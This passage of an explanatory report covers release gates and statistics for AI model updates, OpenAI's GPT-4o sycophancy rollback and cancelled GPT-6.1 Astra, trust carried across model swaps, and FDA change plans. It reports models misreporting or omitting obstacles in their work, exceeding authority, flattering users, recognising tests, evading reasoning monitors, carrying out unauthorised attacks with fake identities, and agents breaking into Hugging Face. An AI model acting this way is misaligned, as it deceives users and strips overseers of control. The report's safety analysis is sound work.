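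p = P(X ≥ b), where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

A small p is evidence that the update made the model less safe. Here b = 12 and c = 20, so p = 0.94 and there is no such evidence. There is also little evidence that the update made the model safer, since 32 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, 22% of the time.

Testing both models on the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because requests that both handle in the same way add no noise. The difference between their unsafe rates has a standard error of less than 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 if the developer had tested each model on a separate set of 1,000 requests.

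The two sizes of gpt-oss are a real example. Out of 80 runs, the larger model misbehaved in 10 where the smaller one had been safe, and was safe in 4 where the smaller one had misbehaved. That gives p = 0.09, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. For Qwen 3.6 the counts were 1 and 13, and an improvement that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Both probabilities are slightly too low, because the two versions of a scenario are not independent.

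A gate that blocks an update only when p is below 0.05 is quite permissive. If 32 cases changed between safe and unsafe, it would block the update only if at least 22 of them had turned unsafe. If four cases turned unsafe and none turned safe, p would be 0.06 and the update would pass. A high p may mean only that the test had too few cases to detect the harm.

### SURE and the choice of judge

*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, 2026) proposes a paired gate for language models used in public services. The developer fixes the safety test and the judge beforehand, then applies an exact paired test to the two models' results. The outcome is RELEASE, BLOCK or ESCALATE, and ESCALATE leaves the decision to people. The gate also produces an audit card that records the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, and how the judge compares with human reviewers.

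Han and colleagues tried the gate on 10 pairs of models with 12 judges, and it rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Switching to another paired statistical test changed the outcome in only 1 of 96 comparisons. The choice of judge mattered more, since between none and 11 of the 12 judges would have blocked the update, depending on the pair. Part of that range must reflect real differences between the updates, but when 11 judges block an update and one does not, the developer's choice of judge can determine whether it ships.

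Five people also labelled 300 cases without knowing the judges' verdicts. Using these labels, the researchers found that some judges gave stable results that were not very informative about safety. A judge that called every answer safe would be perfectly consistent but would never block anything. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who publishes a judge's results also report how many unsafe answers it catches and how many safe ones it wrongly flags.

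### How often a gate makes the wrong decision

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates of a gate called AGO, measured in simulation. An Italian consulting firm uses AGO to assess systems that look up documents before they answer. AGO uses test results to estimate the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three points below the old one's. In the stricter of its two settings, it sends the update to human review if that probability is at least 40% and blocks it at 80% or more.

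The researchers simulated updates that were truly five points worse, unchanged or five points better, with 1,000 trials for each. They compared AGO with a simple rule that releases the update unless its observed pass rate is more than three points lower.

| Test cases | Worse update, released by the simple rule | Worse update, released by AGO | Unchanged update, reviewed or blocked by AGO | Better update, released by AGO |
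|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 30.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

Even with 200 test cases, AGO released more than a fifth of the worse updates and held back nearly a quarter of the unchanged ones. These errors are common because the difference between two 200-case runs has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, not much less than the 5-point loss the gate is supposed to detect. The more lenient setting sometimes released more of the worse updates than the simple rule did.

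AGO treats the two runs as independent even when they use the same cases, which overstates the uncertainty. Zeloni and colleagues consider this cautious because it sends more updates to review. But when the observed loss is more than three points, the extra uncertainty lowers the estimated probability towards 50% and makes an outright block less likely. They plan to add a paired comparison.

Some of AGO's other rules do not depend on statistics. A missing test result can never count as a pass. If the AI judge changes, the operator has to validate the new one against human labels, using at least 100 labelled cases for important decisions. This precaution is sensible because a bad judge can look competent. In the researchers' tests, a cheap judge wrote well-formed, plausible explanations for verdicts that were barely better than chance.

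### Whether one new severe failure should block an update

AGO also lists critical failures, such as leaking personal data, and a single one blocks the whole release, however good the average is. The case for such a rule is strong, because corrections elsewhere do not make up for a serious new harm, and statistical gates are weakest where failures are rare.

But if the rule applied to every new severe failure, it would stop almost any update to a model that sometimes fails. Suppose the old model fails severely on 0.5% of test cases and the new one on 0.25%, and that the failures are independent. On 1,000 cases, there is a 92% chance that the new model fails at least once where the old one did not. The rule would block an update that halves the rate of severe failures. On 100 cases the chance is 22%, so a developer could get the same update approved by testing less.

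Blocking an update also leaves the old model's failures in place. In the table of 1,000 requests, an operator who rejects the new model avoids 12 unsafe answers but keeps 20 that the new model would have corrected. Rejecting the new model is clearly right if the 12 include instructions for making a weapon and the 20 are rude remarks, but not if the two groups are equally harmful.

A better rule is to stop automatic release after any new severe failure and investigate, which is the purpose of a verdict like ESCALATE. The developer can run the failed case many times on both models to check that the failure is new. If it is, the developer should fix it before release, at least for kinds of harm it listed in advance as unacceptable. The developer should also run the same cases on an older reference version, because losses small enough to pass the gate can add up over successive releases.

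## Two OpenAI updates: one withdrawn after release, one stopped before it

A release gate can only catch faults that its tests measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after good test results. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release. In tests, that model had been less honest about its work than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

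### How training made GPT-4o more agreeable

*Sycophancy* in an AI model is a tendency to seek people's approval even when this makes its answers worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model can do this by exploiting quirks in the people who judge its replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, reports that the updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

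OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Engineers often test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them and evaluate the result. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings come from several *reward signals*, one of which might measure correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the reply.

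The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 less than a candid one on the main signal and 0.5 more on user approval. With 10% of the weight on approval, the flattering reply's total is 0.13 lower (0.9 × −0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5), so training discourages flattery. Two proposed changes would each add 10 percentage points to that weight. With either one alone, the flattering reply's total is still 0.06 lower. With both, it is 0.01 higher, so training starts to encourage flattery, which an engineer who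 tested the changes one at a time would not see.

### Why the test results looked good

OpenAI's *offline* tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

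No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a release test.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward signal used. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a trial, whether it has become more useful or just more agreeable. The trial therefore could not show whether the model had become too agreeable, the fault this training was most likely to cause.

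Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, came closest to finding the problem. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### What a rollback can undo

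The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a *rollback* to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The first users to receive the update had it for up to five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier account, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

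The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the old model, controlled every copy of the new one, and found the fault within days. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it. Rare faults can also go unnoticed for months, and by then customers may have built products around the new model.

Rolling back to the old model is itself a model update, so an operator who has moved an alarm threshold to suit the new version has to move it back. A rollback also can't reverse what people did on the new model's advice. This limit matters more for agents, because restoring the old model does not recover files the new one deleted or recall messages it sent.

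OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

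### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Sixteen months after making those promises, OpenAI blocked a release over concerns about honesty and reliability. It had released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to add its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in October. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

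Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

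The same model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. This strength may be related to the model's second fault, because an agent that does not stop to ask will finish more tasks. A user trial might well have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason, much as the 2025 trial favoured a flattering model. Users would also have had trouble noticing the dishonesty, since they often rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

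This time, OpenAI had tests for both kinds of fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published safety report on the predecessor, lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings. It also lists tests of deception, including one in which the model's search tool is broken.

OpenAI had also recently made its requirements stricter. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer, tightened security and raised its alignment thresholds, the standards for how well a model must follow human intentions.

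### How the faults fared in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while working on the faults, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes a test called "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the report's main findings. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done.

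This omission resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, since both give the user a misleading account of the work. OpenAI therefore does not block every model that reports its work less honestly than the one before. The omissions may have been less serious or less frequent than the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, but the summary findings don't settle this because they compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, the last version released, and not with the cancelled one.

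Two other findings make the similar scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, who already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

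Reactions after the release suggest that the model still had trouble keeping to its task. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes mostly negative feedback and writes that the model often goes beyond what the user intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". These reactions are anecdotal, and annoyed users may be more likely to post.

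### Comparisons, fixed standards and testers' judgement

In 2025, OpenAI relied mainly on favourable test scores and users' preferences, and less on its testers' judgement. In 2026, Jain said OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release because it was worse than its predecessor in two areas and "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, but the decision did not depend on impressions alone.

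On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to GPT-6 Astra's system card saying that it had changed some of its alignment tests. It also published Astra's results on the new versions, so later models can be compared with Astra on the same tests. A paired test could also show which behaviour had become worse, if its cases covered that behaviour.

But a new model can match its predecessor and still be unsafe. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Jackson reports that Robert Kirk of the Institute said the model also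 attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI's own tests had been more favourable. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, because ordinary coding work gives a model fewer opportunities to attack than a simulation designed to test for attacks. Anyone using GPT-6 Astra as the baseline for its successors has to say which behaviour they are comparing.

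A fixed standard prevents a developer from approving a bad model just because the last one was equally bad. It works only for faults that someone has thought to measure, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no such standard for sycophancy. Expert testers can notice an unfamiliar fault, and their feeling that something is off is a good reason for a short delay, though a weak one for cancelling a release. OpenAI could have asked its testers for examples of what bothered them and then compared the old and new models on similar conversations. Since the update fixed no urgent problem that OpenAI has described, a delay would probably have done little harm.

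### A decision that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI says it publishes system cards for big launches, so a cancelled model would not normally get one. Without knowing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the standard it missed, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard to a more profitable product. They also cannot tell whether staff still use the model. OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally, and deciding not to sell a model does not by itself stop the company from using it.

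The GPT-4o decision was easier to judge because millions of people saw the result. When a developer blocks a release, nobody finds out what would have happened, so an overly strict decision may go unnoticed.

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after the cancellation. Even if OpenAI remains careful, a competitor may not. Jackson also points to OpenAI's failures to contain its agents and to disclose incidents promptly. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

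OpenAI's published rules keep the decision within the company. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep using its own rules alongside legal requirements, including where its practices go further than the law. Altman has called for slower AI development and stronger safety measures across the industry, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

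Outsiders already do some of the testing. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes alignment evaluations by the AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Such findings can embarrass a developer or lead it to delay a release, but under OpenAI's framework the company's leadership still makes the final decision. Besides a summary of the new model's results, an outside body with the power to block a release would need the release standard in advance and access to both the old and new models, so that it could run the same tests on each.

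## An old system's safe record as evidence about its replacement

When a developer replaces the model behind an AI agent that has worked safely for months, the operator has to decide how much freedom to allow the new model. Statisticians and reliability engineers have studied the same problem of how much an old record can support a claim about something new in drug trials and nuclear safety.

### What a clean record shows

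Suppose a coding agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. If it fails on each task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so any higher failure rate would make the clean record unlikely. In general, after n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*.

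The bound holds only for the mix of tasks in the record. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and notes that they can also apply it to subgroups. If only 30 of the agent's 3,000 tasks accessed a live database, the bound for that kind of task is about 10%.

Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) tested revised instructions for a personal health assistant and found no violations in 84 runs, which by the rule gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the violation rate. But the 84 runs were 28 attacks tried three times each. If each attack always ends the same way, there are only 28 independent results and the bound is about 10%.

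### Three ways to count the old record

Now the developer replaces the agent's model. The operator could ignore the 3,000 tasks, count them all as if the new model had done them, or count a fraction of them. The *power prior* is a standard way to do the last of these. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, define it by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

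prior for the new study ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a × initial prior

The initial prior describes what the analyst believed before seeing any data. For a clean record of 3,000 tasks, the likelihood is (1 − p)^3,000. With a weight of a = 0.3 it becomes (1 − p)^900, exactly as if the record had held 900 tasks. The 95% upper bounds are then:

| Weight on the old record | Tasks carried over | Bound on the day of the swap | After 100 clean tasks | After 1,000 clean tasks |
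|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start again) | 0 | none | 3% | 0.30% |
| 0.3 | 900 | 0.33% | 0.30% | 0.16% |
| 1 (count everything) | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

How much weight the operator gives the old system's record matters most in the first weeks after the replacement, when the operator has to decide on permissions and has little other evidence.

A fixed weight also makes the new model's failures count for too little. Suppose the new model fails twice in its first 100 tasks. Those tasks alone give an upper bound of about 6% on its failure rate. Adding the 900 borrowed tasks lowers the bound to 0.6%, and adding all 3,000 lowers it to 0.2%. But if the true rate were 0.2%, the chance of two or more failures in 100 tasks would be less than 2%. The operator should conclude that the old record was a poor guide to the new model and stop using it.

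### What could justify a weight

The weight given to the old model's record is a judgement about how similar the two models are, and it cannot be determined from that record alone. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls the difficulty of choosing this weight the main criticism of the method. Ibrahim and Chen let the analyst give the weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, but the results then depend on which distribution the analyst chooses.

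Ibrahim and Chen show this with two trials of the AIDS drug AZT, using the older one, with 823 patients, to help interpret the newer one, with 183. In four of their five analyses, the average weight on the old trial was between 0.02 and 0.26, and the data were compatible with the drug having no effect. In the fifth, which favoured the old trial most strongly, the average weight was 0.53 and the estimated benefit was just distinguishable from zero. They advise analysts to try several settings and never to rely on one.

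An operator can easily choose a weight that gives the answer they want. To get a bound of 0.2%, for instance, they would use a weight of 0.5. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks drug companies to fix such priors in advance and justify them scientifically, according to Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. The same practice would suit an operator, who could write down the weight before seeing how the new model performs.

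The weight given to the old system's record could be based on a direct comparison of the two models' behaviour. To identify requests that need inspection, *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions of a system choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining, asking a person or taking an action. This share would be a weak basis for the weight when failures are rare. If the old model fails on 0.1% of tasks and the new one behaves differently on only 1%, the new model's failure rate could still be as high as 1.1%.

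The operator's own history of updates would be a better basis for deciding how much weight to give the old system's record. If the failure rate stayed much the same through the last five updates, it is reasonable to give the record substantial weight. Public test results are less encouraging, since the misconduct rate of OpenAI's GPT models on ODCV-Bench more than tripled between versions 5.1 and 5.5.

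### A replacement believed to be better

Discounting treats the new system as similar to the old one, but with more uncertainty about its reliability. Operators usually hold the more specific belief that the new system is probably better but might be worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what that belief lets operators conclude about the new system's reliability.

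Their example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They assume that the replacement does the same job under the same conditions, and that each system has a fixed but unknown probability of failing whenever it has to act. The assessor supplies three numbers:

- p, a failure rate that the old system probably does not exceed;
- α, the probability that it does exceed p;
- c, the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one.

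Many different sets of beliefs fit these three numbers. The method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, picks the set that gives the new system the highest expected probability of failing. Before any tests of the new system, and provided c is larger than α, that worst case is

1 − (c − α) × (1 − p)

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than 0.1% of the time, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 89%, and if they are, the new system also fails less than 0.1% of the time. The assessor has set no limit on the new system's failures in the remaining 11% of cases, so in the worst case it fails every time. In that case, the expected failure probability is 0.89 × 0.1% + 0.11 × 100%, or about 11%.

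Almost all of the 11% comes from doubt about the replacement. The worst case would still be 10% if the assessor knew for certain that the old system met the 0.1% limit. For the coding agent, it would be 15%, because 3,000 clean tasks give only 95% confidence that the agent meets that limit. Extending the old record to 4,600 clean tasks would raise that confidence to 99% but lower the worst case only to 11%.

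### What a few clean tests add

Hardly anyone thinks that a new model which turns out worse will fail on every task, and a handful of tests can rule that out. This table gives the worst-case expected failure probability after clean tests of the new system, with the same 99% confidence in the old one:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
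|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Ten clean tests reduce the worst-case probability of failure from 11% to about 0.5%. A system that failed most of the time would almost certainly have failed at least one test, so the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about 10% of the time. Without the old record, ten clean tests would give a 95% bound of about 26%, so the 0.5% figure depends mostly on the old record.

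The figures never fall below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor claimed only that the old system fails at most 0.1% of the time and that the new one is no worse. In the worst case consistent with those claims, both fail exactly 0.1% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues get lower figures by adding a belief that the old system may be perfect. If the assessor gives that a 50% chance, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.004%, even with 90% confidence in the replacement. Such a belief can be reasonable for a small program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to defend for a language model. An operator whose new model has completed 10,000 clean tasks can rely on those instead, which give a 95% bound of 0.03% on the failure rate.

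The paper also warns against counting the whole record, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Treating the new system as exactly as good as the old one and then updating on its tests can understate the risk, although it seems cautious. If the old system might have failed 1% of the time, the new one might fail 0.02% of the time, which is much harder for tests to expose. In one of the paper's examples, this method gives a 0.0009% chance of failure after 100,000 clean tests, about a third of the worst case of 0.0026%.

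The number of tests the old record saves depends on the confidence in the replacement. With complete certainty, 100,000 clean tests supported that 0.0026% claim, whereas a standard calculation that ignores the old system requires 175,000. With 90% confidence, 100,000 clean tests supported only a 0.011% claim, for which the standard calculation requires about 40,000. So at 90% confidence the conservative method requires more testing than the standard calculation, although the comparison is rough because the two define a claim differently.

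### Where confidence in the replacement could come from

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several kinds of evidence that a replacement is no worse than the old system, and the reasons to doubt each. Two of these kinds of evidence are closely relevant to AI models.

If an engineer adds an independent safety monitor to an existing system and changes nothing else, the new system will fail only where the old one would have failed too, so confidence that it is at least as safe can be very high. The evidence is weaker when a company builds a new system by methods that generally produce better ones, because it is evidence about the methods, and this particular system may be unusually bad.

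When an operator replaces a language model, the old model's safe record provides only this weaker kind of evidence, even if the checks stay the same, because the new model fails in some cases that the old one handled correctly (negative flips). The record is much stronger evidence when the operator keeps the model and adds a check on its actions.

The conditions of use can change as well. Littlewood and colleagues cite the example of engineers who reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would put no more strain on it. People tend to give a more capable agent harder jobs, and the old agent's record is little evidence of how safely the new one will do them.

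### How approval habits change

People using AI agents skip most of this reasoning and relax their supervision gradually, the way they learn when to trust an adviser. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions let the agent act without asking for any approval. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Many had therefore moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

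The agent's longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause and that growing trust may have been another. The smooth increase also suggests that users did not restrict the agent more after each release. However, the data combine all users in a fast-growing user base and do not track individuals through a change of model.

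Some permissions are explicit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking for approval. A typical rule allows any Python program. The rule doesn't specify a model, so it still applies when the model is replaced.

The same data cast doubt on the records. Users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would.

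The rule of three assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of failures and the rest go undetected, 3,000 tasks with no observed failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.7% instead of 0.1%. Some failures, such as a deleted database, are obvious without a review, but a leaked password may go unnoticed.

### Resetting permissions or carrying them over

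An operator could tie every permission to a model version, so that it lapses when the model changes and someone has to grant it again. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is a precedent. According to Salako and colleagues, it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this arguably too strict. Small changes can ruin a reliable system, but they rarely do, and the old evidence is still relevant.

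Resetting has drawbacks. Reviewing 3,000 tasks at two minutes each takes 100 hours. An operator who wants to avoid that may keep the old model, even if the new one is safer. At 1,000 tasks a day, keeping a model that fails 0.1% of the time instead of switching to one that fails 0.05% of the time causes about 15 extra failures a month. The review may also achieve little, since the testers caught few dangerous commands after their fiftieth request.

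Carrying permissions over takes little work, but it assumes that the new model's failures will resemble the old one's in kind as well as number. Operators remove checks on tasks the old model handled reliably, so nobody will be checking if the new model fails at them. Even deliberate safety fixes carry over imperfectly. *Safe Personal RSI* repaired an assistant's instructions on one Qwen model until they passed the tests, then gave them to a newer Qwen model. Violations under attack on the newer model fell from 69.0% of runs to 17.9%, a large improvement but still far from safe.

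Resetting is therefore most justified for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting backups. These are usually a small share of an agent's work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, so asking for approval again for those alone would add few interruptions.

For everything else, checking each action may be safer than either policy. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to review actions, and the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest saved rules, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. These figures come from the product's vendor, and the classifier is also a monitor, so its threshold may need resetting when a model changes.

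### Staged rollout and the sample it needs

In a *staged rollout*, the operator gives the new model a small share of the work or limited permissions, and extends them as the model builds its own record. Anthropic did something somewhat like this with auto mode, which it made the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026 while giving large companies more time to review it.

A stage can reveal only failures that are common enough to occur during it. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

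| Tasks in the stage | True failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

By the rule of three, it takes about 3/p tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, where p is the failure rate. If the failure rate is 0.1%, a rollout to 100 tasks will show no failures about nine times out of ten.

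Showing that the new model is *worse* takes even more data. If the old model is known to fail 0.1% of the time and the new one fails twice as often, the operator needs about 9,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the old model's failure rate is also uncertain, the operator can assign tasks at random to both models. This takes about 18,500 tasks per model, but it also keeps a change in the work from being mistaken for a difference between the models.

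The stages can still limit the damage, because the worst models fail soonest. An operator might have a person closely review the first 30 tasks, which would probably expose a failure rate of 10% or more. For the next 270, the agent could make any reversible change. It could take irreversible actions only after completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, including enough that closely resemble those actions, since success on easy tasks is poor evidence about hard ones. After a serious failure at any stage, the agent would return to the previous one.

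The old system's record can help an operator decide how quickly to proceed. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an operator with good grounds for confidence in the new model can learn a great deal from ten clean tests. Such an operator can reasonably move through the early stages faster, but the last stage requires the new model's own results.

A small operator may never complete 3,000 tasks on one model. At 20 tasks a day, that would take 150 days, and a developer such as DeepSeek may replace its model about every two months. The operator would then have to start again after about 1,200 tasks, with an upper bound of 0.25% on the failure rate. Developers and large customers can collect 3,000 tasks in hours, so a small operator would learn more from their published failure counts, broken down by model version and type of action, than from its own record.

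## Medical software whose changes are approved in advance

Operators usually decide how far to trust a new model after it arrives, but in the United States the maker of a medical device can get some changes to its AI software approved before making them. The maker writes a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release those changes without applying again.

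Without a change plan approved in advance, any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. Most makers therefore lock their models once the device is authorised, according to *AEGIS*, which counts more than 1,500 machine-learning devices authorised by June 2026. Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one.

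### What a plan contains

Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022. The FDA explained what it expects in a final guidance document two years later, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts:

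- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and in combination.

If an update misses its pass mark, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update. The maker may test again only if the cause is unrelated to the plan. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling an illegal device.

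### Where the line falls

The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices. Four of them are:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity still close to the original's | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Check for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
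| Analysis of skin lesions for family doctors | Use on phones whose cameras meet a stated specification | Use with a thermal camera, or by patients themselves |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with one particular condition | The same change, tested against a different standard of truth |

*Sensitivity* is the medical name for the true-positive rate, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients a test correctly clears.

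In the intensive-care example, the maker retrained the model to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stayed the same, but the model gained an unplanned ability to predict trouble. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contains no test of it. In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change, but the maker could not follow the agreed method for deciding which answers were correct.

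Fibresolve is a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that its makers updated it under a plan. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and the makers also checked that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

### Replacing the whole model

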